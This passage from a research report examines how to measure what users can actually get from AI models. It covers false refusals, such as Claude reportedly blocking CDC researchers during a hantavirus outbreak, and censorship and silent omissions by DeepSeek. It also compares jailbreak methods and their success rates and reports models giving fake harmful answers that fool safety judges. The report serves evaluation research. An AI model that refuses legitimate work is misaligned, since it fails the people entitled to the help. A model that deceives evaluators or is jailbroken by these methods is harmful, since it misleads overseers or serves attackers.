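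Governments can also delay access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). On 30 June the company made Fable 5 widely available again, but restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the federal government had approved, so laboratories outside the United States still could not use it. Even where access returned that day, the 18-day suspension would have delayed a scientist as much as an 18-day wait for verification.

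### The hantavirus case

In 2026, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with attempts by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This account comes from Digital Trends, which summarises an investigation by the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* draws on the same investigation but uses stronger wording, saying that Claude "blocked" the researchers. Neither article gives the number of refusals, the tasks involved or how long the problem lasted, so this credible report of a false refusal cannot be placed on an access curve.

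Two other obstacles make the case harder to interpret, and a false refusal rate would include neither. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that by mid-April the CDC's parent department had told its employees to stop using Claude, while ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. The department's email, quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, ended access through the department's own computing environment. In mid-May, the CDC (2026) was still responding to the outbreak, which it linked to the cruise ship MV Hondius. If the ban was still in force then, the researchers must have used Claude by some other route, and the ban may have hindered the agency more than the refusals did. The second obstacle was a shutdown. The CDC (2026) announced the end of the response on 24 June, and Anthropic's two newest models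 were offline for everyone during the last 12 days of the response.

How much the refusals hindered the researchers also depends on what they did next. Switching to ChatGPT or Gemini might have taken a minute, unless those refused too. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make the company's models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

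The investigation also covered tests in which Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The Next Web gives success rates of 8% to 88% across the 15 models Cisco tested. If patient testers got past the same safeguards that stopped the CDC's scientists, Claude was behaving like system Y. But the two groups probably sent different requests, perhaps to different versions of Claude, and the scientists may not have tried very hard to get around a refusal. To find out, an evaluator would have to have public-health scientists do their ordinary tasks and hired testers try harmful requests on the same subject, using the same version of the model.

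### Separating safety from politics

People disagree about who is entitled to politically censored content. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, point out that many refusals by the Chinese model DeepSeek can be understood as compliance with Chinese law, but may seem unreasonable to a history class studying the events. A tester can draw the curve without settling this disagreement, but has to say whose standard decides which refusals count as false.

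It would still help to know whether a model refuses a request because the request is dangerous or because it is political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these reasons by masking the political intent of 3,600 requests. Half came from tweets censored in five countries, and half from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which the team adapted to other countries. To mask each request, the team had GPT-4o extract its topics, then asked the model under test whether it could answer questions about them.

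| Model | Refused, original request | Refused, masked request | Share of refusal rate that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |

These rates exclude irrelevant and nonsensical replies, which made up 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the masked requests. Its 26.7% refusal rate is calculated from the remaining 13%, so refusals made up only about 3.5% of all its replies. The DeepSeek model in the table is a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, so its results may not apply to R1 itself.

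Yadav and colleagues count any refusal of a masked request as censorship, since a question that only names topics has little harmful intent. Yet they also write that a fall in refusals after masking suggests political censorship. Llama 3.3 70B censors least of the seven models by the first standard but most by the second, because its refusal rate fell by 97% after masking. Neither conclusion is reliable, because masking removes the request itself along with the political intent. A model can offer to answer questions about a protest without answering any, so the low rates in the third column don't show that anyone could get the content.

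The team's other method removes information about politics from the model's internal representation of a request without changing the wording. This cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo's from 21.0% to 9.4%. Politics evidently affected Llama's refusals, but the procedure can also damage a model. It left LlamaGuard 3, which screens requests for safety, unable to screen them at all.

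A simpler check is to give the same text to a system from a company under different political pressures. Dai and colleagues did this with Wikipedia pages on 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused to repeat about 31% of them. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5.2%, its highest rate for any category, most often for violence. The history involved was often violent, so some refusals on these subjects may come from ordinary rules about violence. The difference of about 26 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek withheld for other reasons.

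### What DeepSeek's reasoning contained

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) appear to have found censorship in DeepSeek-R1, most of which a count of refusals would have missed. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could check whether the answer left out anything in the reasoning.

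On 12 topics (1.9%), the system returned an error message or nothing. On another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. A refusal rate would include only the first 12 of these 84 cases. The 84 cases were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and none involved technology or the environment.

The keyword test is crude, because an answer can discuss a protest without using the word, or use the word without describing what happened. The comparison group was also small, with 20 topics unrelated to China. None of them produced an error or lost all its keywords, but there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no cases in 20 even if the true rate were the same 13% as for the sensitive topics.

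The team then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as what R1 would have written without interference. For 52 of the 286 topics about particular events, V3's answer contained the word "transparency" and R1's did not. On broader topics, R1 used some words common in the Communist Party's newspaper more often than V3 did. It used "innovation" more frequently than V3 on 49 topics and less frequently on 17. However, two models will word an answer differently even when they start from the same reasoning, and V3 may have political restrictions of its own. The two answers were significantly less alike than those in the comparison group in only three of the twelve subject areas: Covid-19, social issues and the environment.

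A measure of effective access should count a model's reasoning as part of what the user gets when the reasoning is visible. R1 might give an honest account of an event in its reasoning and an evasive one in its answer. Someone using an app that hides the reasoning would get only the evasive account. The same model therefore needs two access curves, one with the reasoning visible and one with it hidden. The gap between them measures how much content is lost between the reasoning and the answer.

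### The same page in another language, model or month

AI Watchman, a monitoring system by Dai and colleagues, measures how refusals vary with the language, the model and the date. From July to September 2025, it asked models roughly every two weeks to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Wikipedia is encyclopedic and free to copy, so most refusals were probably false ones. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

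In this test, the person asking already has the text, so the result doesn't directly measure what someone could learn by asking a question. The advantage is that the tester knows exactly what a complete answer looks like.

The fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may have little to do with the subjects of the pages. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Excluding these refusals would reduce both models' refusal rates to just over 1%, if the percentages apply to the same set of replies. However, the stated reason isn't always reliable. GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of the Uyghurs too long and complex, but had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

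DeepSeek's refusal rate on Chinese sensitive topics was 31.4% in English and 30.5% in Chinese, but users would not have got the same content in the two languages. Refusals in English more often concerned freedom of speech and liberalism, while those in Chinese more often concerned the persecution of intellectuals. When DeepSeek didn't refuse, it was more likely to repeat the page word for word in English and to summarise it in Chinese. In an early trial about Taiwan, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but not in Russian.

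Asking again would help much more with some models than with others. Over the summer, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages at one time and repeated them at another, more than the 120 or so pages it refused in a typical round. DeepSeek did this with only 7 pages in English, out of nearly 80 refused per round, and 3 in Chinese. DeepSeek's curve for these pages would be almost flat, like system B's. Some of GPT-4.1's inconsistency may be due to changes OpenAI made during the summer rather than to chance.

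Dai and colleagues also saw sudden changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%. But each topic began with only ten pages, and the rise for abortion came from just two. The team suggests that news events may have contributed but says it can't establish this.

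To check the abortion result, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 some of the pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. Weekly tests would cost an estimated $11,000 to $14,000 a year, and repeating every request 100 times would raise that about a hundredfold. It would be cheaper to retest only the pages whose results have just changed and a random sample of the others.

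### When the refusal rate falls

Dai and colleagues found that models often didn't refuse to reproduce a page but still failed to do so. The models summarised the page, removed parts of it, or agreed to repeat it and then stopped partway. The team left these replies out of the refusal rate and didn't calculate a separate rate for them, because finding them meant reading hundreds of candidate replies by hand. GPT-5's lower refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how much more of the text its users received.

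If R is the share of requests refused, and O is the share that get some other unusable reply, the share fulfilled is

1 − R − O.

A fall in the refusal rate (R) improves access only if the omission rate (O) rises by less. Suppose a model refused 30 of 100 questions about a censored event and answered the other 70 fully. A new version refuses 5, leaves the central facts out of 40 answers and answers 55 fully. Refusals have fallen by 25 percentage points but omissions have risen by 40, so the share of questions answered fully has fallen by 15.

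DeepSeek's replies about Taiwan changed in a similar way. In February 2025 the model refused to repeat a Wikipedia passage. In April it replied with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A count of refusals would show an improvement, although the user still didn't get the passage. GPT-4.1 never repeated the page "Abortion" in 100 repeated requests. It refused 88 times and failed in some less explicit way the other 12 times. If OpenAI had turned all 88 refusals into less explicit failures, the refusal rate would have dropped from 88% to zero without anyone receiving the page.

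Like the bland answers discussed earlier, silent omissions give readers no reason to look elsewhere. In the example above, suppose half of the people who meet a refusal find the answer somewhere else, while nobody notices the omissions. Then 85 of the 100 people end up with the facts with the old version, compared with 57 or 58 with the new one.

Replacing a refusal with a summary can still help some users. A student who wants an outline of a long article may be better off with an accurate summary than with a refusal or the full text, but a lawyer who needs the exact wording gains nothing from a summary. The tester should therefore decide what each user needs before scoring the replies, and check separately whether users can tell when a reply leaves something out.

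## Where blocking and friction measures disagree, and what to report

A refusal rate can fall while users get less of what they asked for, so a tester who reports only that rate may be wrong about whether access rose or fell. Other measures also have weaknesses, and some cost thousands of times as much to run.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs | Cost to run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
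| Refusal rate | How often does the system refuse a first request? | One answer per request and a way to recognise refusals | Under $1 for 200 requests | Counts evasive, wrong or useless answers as access |
| Success within k attempts | What can someone get by trying k times? | Up to k graded answers per request | About $72 for 200 requests with k = 100 | The judge's mistakes build up as k grows |
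| Cost per success | What does a success cost someone who would accept any of the answers? | A log of every query and token, including failures | As above, plus any helper models the attacker uses | Depends on the method and on when the tester gives up |
| Expert hours | How long does a skilled person take to get through? | Times for each tester, including those who fail | Weeks of specialists' pay | Few testers, and a new patch or published jailbreak makes the time out of date |
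| Share of askers who succeed | How many people of a given kind end up with the content? | A sample of such people, free to stop when they like | Hundreds of participants | Paid volunteers may be more or less persistent than real askers |

The dollar figures exclude grading and are based on the GPT-4o price given earlier, about 0.36 cents per answer. Raising k to 1,000 would cost about $716. Extrapolating from 100 attempts, as Feng and colleagues do, would cost a tenth of that.

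The refusal rate and success within a fixed k are blocking measures, while cost per success and expert hours are friction measures. The share of askers who succeed also depends on how long people keep trying, which makes it the closest to what a policymaker wants to know. But it also takes the most resources to measure. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allowed for nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time.

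### Two systems that no single number can rank

Suppose a tester measures what people obtain from two systems, G and H, after one hour and after forty.

| Share of requests fulfilled | Within one hour | Within forty hours |
|---|---|---|
| System G | 40% | 45% |
| System H | 5% | 90% |

G is more open to someone who will try for an hour, and H is more open to someone who will try for forty hours. Suppose 1,000 people each want one answer, and 990 of them stop after an hour while 10 continue for forty. About 400 people succeed with G and about 59 with H, so G is nearly seven times as open by the share of askers who succeed. Among the ten persistent people, four or five succeed with G and nine with H. H would fulfil more requests than G only if at least 44% of askers were willing to continue for forty hours.

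A developer worried about abusive messages should therefore prefer H, because people send such messages on impulse. A developer worried about help with weapons should probably prefer G, because the few people who persist matter most. For politically censored history, where the aim is access, G is better for casual readers and H is better for determined researchers.

Friction measures don't settle which is stronger either, because the ranking depends on the threshold the tester picks. If the tester reports the time needed to succeed on 50% of requests, G looks stronger than H because testers never reach 50% against it, even though they get 40% of the content in the first hour. If the threshold is 30%, H looks stronger because testers reach it within the hour against G and take longer against H.

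Two measurements also don't determine where the curves cross. If both curves are straight lines, they cross after about 18 hours. If each doubling of the time adds the same number of percentage points, they cross after about five hours. Someone with ten hours would get more from G in one case and more from H in the other, so the tester would need at least one more measurement between the first two.

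The ranking of methods for getting past safeguards can also change with the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. With five calls per request to Llama 3.1 8B, a method that uses a second model to search for wordings succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and one that makes small random changes succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random-change method was ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, the method that was weaker on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. A developer who tested with only one number of calls could easily work on defences against the wrong method.

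### Changing the judge or the number of attempts

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues examined how much a ranking depends on the test procedure. They applied eight methods to three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests. They scored the results separately with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's written criteria. The table gives averages over the three tested models.

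| Method | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting it repeatedly | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Framing it as fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Adding persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first among the eight methods under two procedures and last under the third, partly because many of its answers only translated the request back. The other differences can't be explained by one judge being stricter, because the classifier scored translation far higher than the written criteria did, and fiction far lower. We can't tell how often each judge was wrong without answers that people have labelled independently.

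The persuasion method, which came first under the written criteria, used the same Qwen3 model to write its messages, and a model may favour answers to its own wording. But another method also relied on that model and scored only 20.7%, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee a good score.

Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, rewriting led fiction by 64% to 32% when each request got five separate rewriting searches of up to five rounds each but only one fiction answer. When the team cut rewriting to one search and gave fiction five answers, fiction led by 66% to 16%. If each search had an independent 16% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 58% of the time, so the extra searches could explain most of rewriting's original lead. The team changed both methods at once and didn't repeat the full experiment, so the size of each effect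 is uncertain.

For effective access, it matters more whether the procedures rank the systems in the same order, and they mostly did. Averaged over the eight methods, all three procedures ranked Vicuna as the most open, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2, but the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 varied. Vicuna's rate was about twice Llama 2's under the refusal phrases (87% against 45%) and the classifier (28% against 15%), and nearly five times Llama 2's under the written criteria (47% against 10%).

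An attacker would use the best method rather than the average one, and by that measure the ranking of the two systems is less certain. According to the classifier, the best method for each system succeeded on 30 of the 50 requests to Llama 2 and 29 of the 50 to Qwen3-8B. Under the written criteria, the counts were 15 and 25. The one-request difference under the classifier is too small to count as a reversal, but a reader could conclude from the classifier's results that the two systems are equally open, or from the written criteria that Qwen3-8B is much more open.

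### The case for blocking measures

Refusal counts are cheap enough to run on every version of a product. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 refusal phrases to grade about 215,000 answers instantly and for free. The list also gives the same answer the same grade every time. Results from human testers or a model used as a judge can change between rounds, because testers learn and a company can update the model.

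This repeatability is most useful for tracking changes, because a judge that misestimates the success rate can still correctly detect whether it rose or fell. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) used four judge models to score the same saved answers from tests with and without an added image. In all four sets of scores, the image significantly lowered the success rate, but the estimates of that rate differed by a factor of two to four. The scores differed on answers that had the structure of an attack without the harmful part, and no judge can settle whether those should count as successes.

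But the direction is reliable only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two judges often labeled a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. If a company changed how its model declines requests, a judge's scores could show a fall in safety when only the wording had changed. Human grading of a small sample from each version would reveal most such errors and cost far less than a timed test.

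Blocking measures also suit harms that a single answer can cause, especially when the asker isn't trying to get past the system's safeguards. A teenager in distress who asks about self-harm may act on the first reply. If a million people a day sent such messages and the system mishandled 0.1% of them, 1,000 people a day would get a bad answer. The time an expert needs to break the system has little bearing on that number.

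But someone who persists also needs only one answer. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a person who sends the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. The refusal rate is therefore a good measure of the danger to people who ask once, but success within k attempts is the better measure for a persistent wrongdoer seeking the same answer.

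### The case for friction measures

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a developer only needs to make jailbreaks take more resources than they are worth to realistic attackers, not make them impossible. A refusal rate can't show whether the developer has managed this. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time using attacks adapted to each one, although the defences' creators had reported failure rates near zero. A tester using a fixed set of requests would have missed the problem, however often they repeated the test.

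Someone who prefers blocking measures could fairly point out that Nasr and colleagues also reported a success rate, and got it by using better attacks. Friction measures depend just as much on the attacker, and high measured friction may only mean that the tester chose a weak attack. In tests by He and colleagues, one method succeeded on 98% of requests to a large Llama model but on none to one of OpenAI's open models, even with 100 calls per request. A tester who tried only that method would have judged the OpenAI model unbreakable, but another method succeeded on 97% of the same requests, using about seven calls on average.

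Friction measures have a clearer advantage for safeguards that work by delaying users, such as bans and patches, because only a test that records time can detect the delay. The objection is that such tests are slow and expensive, and their results quickly go out of date. Friction also deters people less when they can copy a method that someone else found.

Researchers also disagree over what to count. Ehghaghi et al. prefer arithmetic operations, which put very different methods on one scale and convert into energy, time or money for a given machine. He et al. object that outsiders can't know how many operations a closed model uses, and that the same amount of computation can involve very different numbers of calls to the target, which are the calls that risk a ban. They count calls to the target and calls to the attacker's own models separately. In their results, the method that needed the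 fewest calls to the target made heavy use of the attacker's model, so either count alone would have been misleading.

Time and token counts can disagree just as sharply. When Xu and colleagues measured both on Llama 3 8B, one method used about 40 times as many tokens as another but took almost the same time (112 seconds compared with 106). It is better to report time and tokens separately, because someone short of money would choose a different method from someone short of time.

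The two kinds of measures work best on different schedules. A developer can count refusals for every version and measure success within k attempts on a sample of requests each time. Timed tests with experts make most sense before a major release, after a change to the safeguards, or when one of the routine measures changes for no obvious reason.

### Better scores without less access

Once a score matters to customers or regulators, developers have a reason to improve the score itself. All five measures can change while the restricted content people can get stays much the same.

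A phrase list is the easiest measure to fool. Suppose a system answers 30 of 100 harmful requests. If its developer trained it to begin those answers with a stock apology, the list would record no successes, though askers would still get all 30 answers. Conversely, a company accused of censorship could cut its refusal rate to zero by replacing refusals with evasive answers.

The problem remains even with better judges. Xu and colleagues warn that a system can earn a high security score by always giving safe-looking but uninformative answers. Such a system keeps harmful content from attackers but is equally useless to everyone else, so a security score needs to be paired with a score for how well the system answers legitimate requests.

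Success within k attempts depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero, a model tends to repeat the same answer, so 100 attempts may reveal little more than one. A developer could report that result even though customers use the model at a higher temperature. Training a model to refuse the published test requests would also improve the score without making restricted content harder to get through other requests. Xu and colleagues used a well-known set of requests from 2024, so they checked for this and concluded that exposure to the set couldn't fully explain why newer models did better.

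The number of tokens used per success can depend heavily on which method the tester picks. Of the methods Xu and colleagues ran on Llama 3 8B, the one that used the fewest tokens took about 889 per request and succeeded 57.5% of the time, while the one that used the most took about 444,000 and succeeded 97% of the time. That is roughly 1,500 and 458,000 tokens per success, a 300-fold difference on the same model. Publishing only the larger number would make the model look very well protected.

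Expert hours increase if the developer hires weaker testers or if the system replies more slowly. One defence that Xu and colleagues tested added about 30 seconds of delay, while the other four added less than four seconds each. Over a search of 200 messages, a 30-second delay per message adds 100 minutes, even if the safeguards are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Legitimate users would wait just as long. The developer of system H could keep the share of askers who succeed at 5% by ending every session after an hour.

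Scores can also mislead when nobody intends it. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, gave more than 80 models harmful requests and a choice between refusing, complying, and giving an answer that only looked harmful. Many models chose the fake answer. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models chose it more often, while GPT-5 almost never did. The test offered faking as an explicit option, with examples, so it doesn't show how often models fake answers in ordinary use. In a separate test, the team told models to fake, and more capable models produced more convincing fakes. All eight judges the team tried mistook many of the fakes for real harmful answers.

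Fake answers make a system look more open than it is, and they also distort friction measures. An automated method normally stops when its judge reports a success. If a system gave a fake answer on the first attempt every time, the test would record 100% success with the lowest possible friction, even though the asker had received nothing useful. Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the deception by examining a model's internal activity. That requires access to the model itself, so an outside tester of a closed product would need the developer's help or an expert to check the answers.

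To make the results harder to game, the tester can keep the test requests secret, use the same settings as the public product, and save every answer so that others can regrade it. Publishing at least one blocking measure and one friction measure also helps, since a trick that improves one will often leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues compare many published comparisons of success rates to a medical study that sets two-year survival on one drug against three-year survival on another. A reader can spot that mistake only if the study gives the number of years. Drawing on their recommendations and the more detailed ones from Nguyen and colleagues, a report on effective access should state:

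- who did the asking, including their skill, their pay, the jailbreaks they already knew and the other tools they could use
- the exact product, with its version, settings and account checks, and the dates of the test
- how many requests there were, who chose them, which topics they covered, and whether the average gives equal weight to requests or to topics
- what counted as a usable answer, and whether the percentage refers to answers or to requests with at least one success
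- who or what graded the answers, and its error rates for each system and each method separately
- the share of requests fulfilled at several levels of effort, with calls, money, working time and waiting time listed separately
- what the same number of attempts achieved with the original, unaltered requests
- how many requests never succeeded and how many people gave up, with the effort they had spent by then
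- how much the result changed when the tester repeated the whole test
- how much effort legitimate users needed for comparable requests on the same system

Testers should choose the effort levels before the test and report all of them, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends, because otherwise they could easily pick the most flattering point afterwards. The same paper points out that the resulting curve depends on the attack method and the judge as well as the model, so two curves are comparable only if they use the same attack method and judge.

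The core of such a report for system H could read as follows. Between 1 and 12 September, eight paid specialists who knew the published jailbreaks tested version 3.2 of the consumer app on 200 biology requests that its developers had never seen. Within one hour of work, they got answers at least 80% as helpful as the reference model's on 5% of the requests. Within forty hours, they did so on 90%. These times exclude two days spent waiting for new accounts. Two biologists checked every success. Repeatedly sending the original requests unchanged for the same forty hours succeeded on 3%. Working biologists got usable answers to 88% of comparable legitimate requests within ten minutes.
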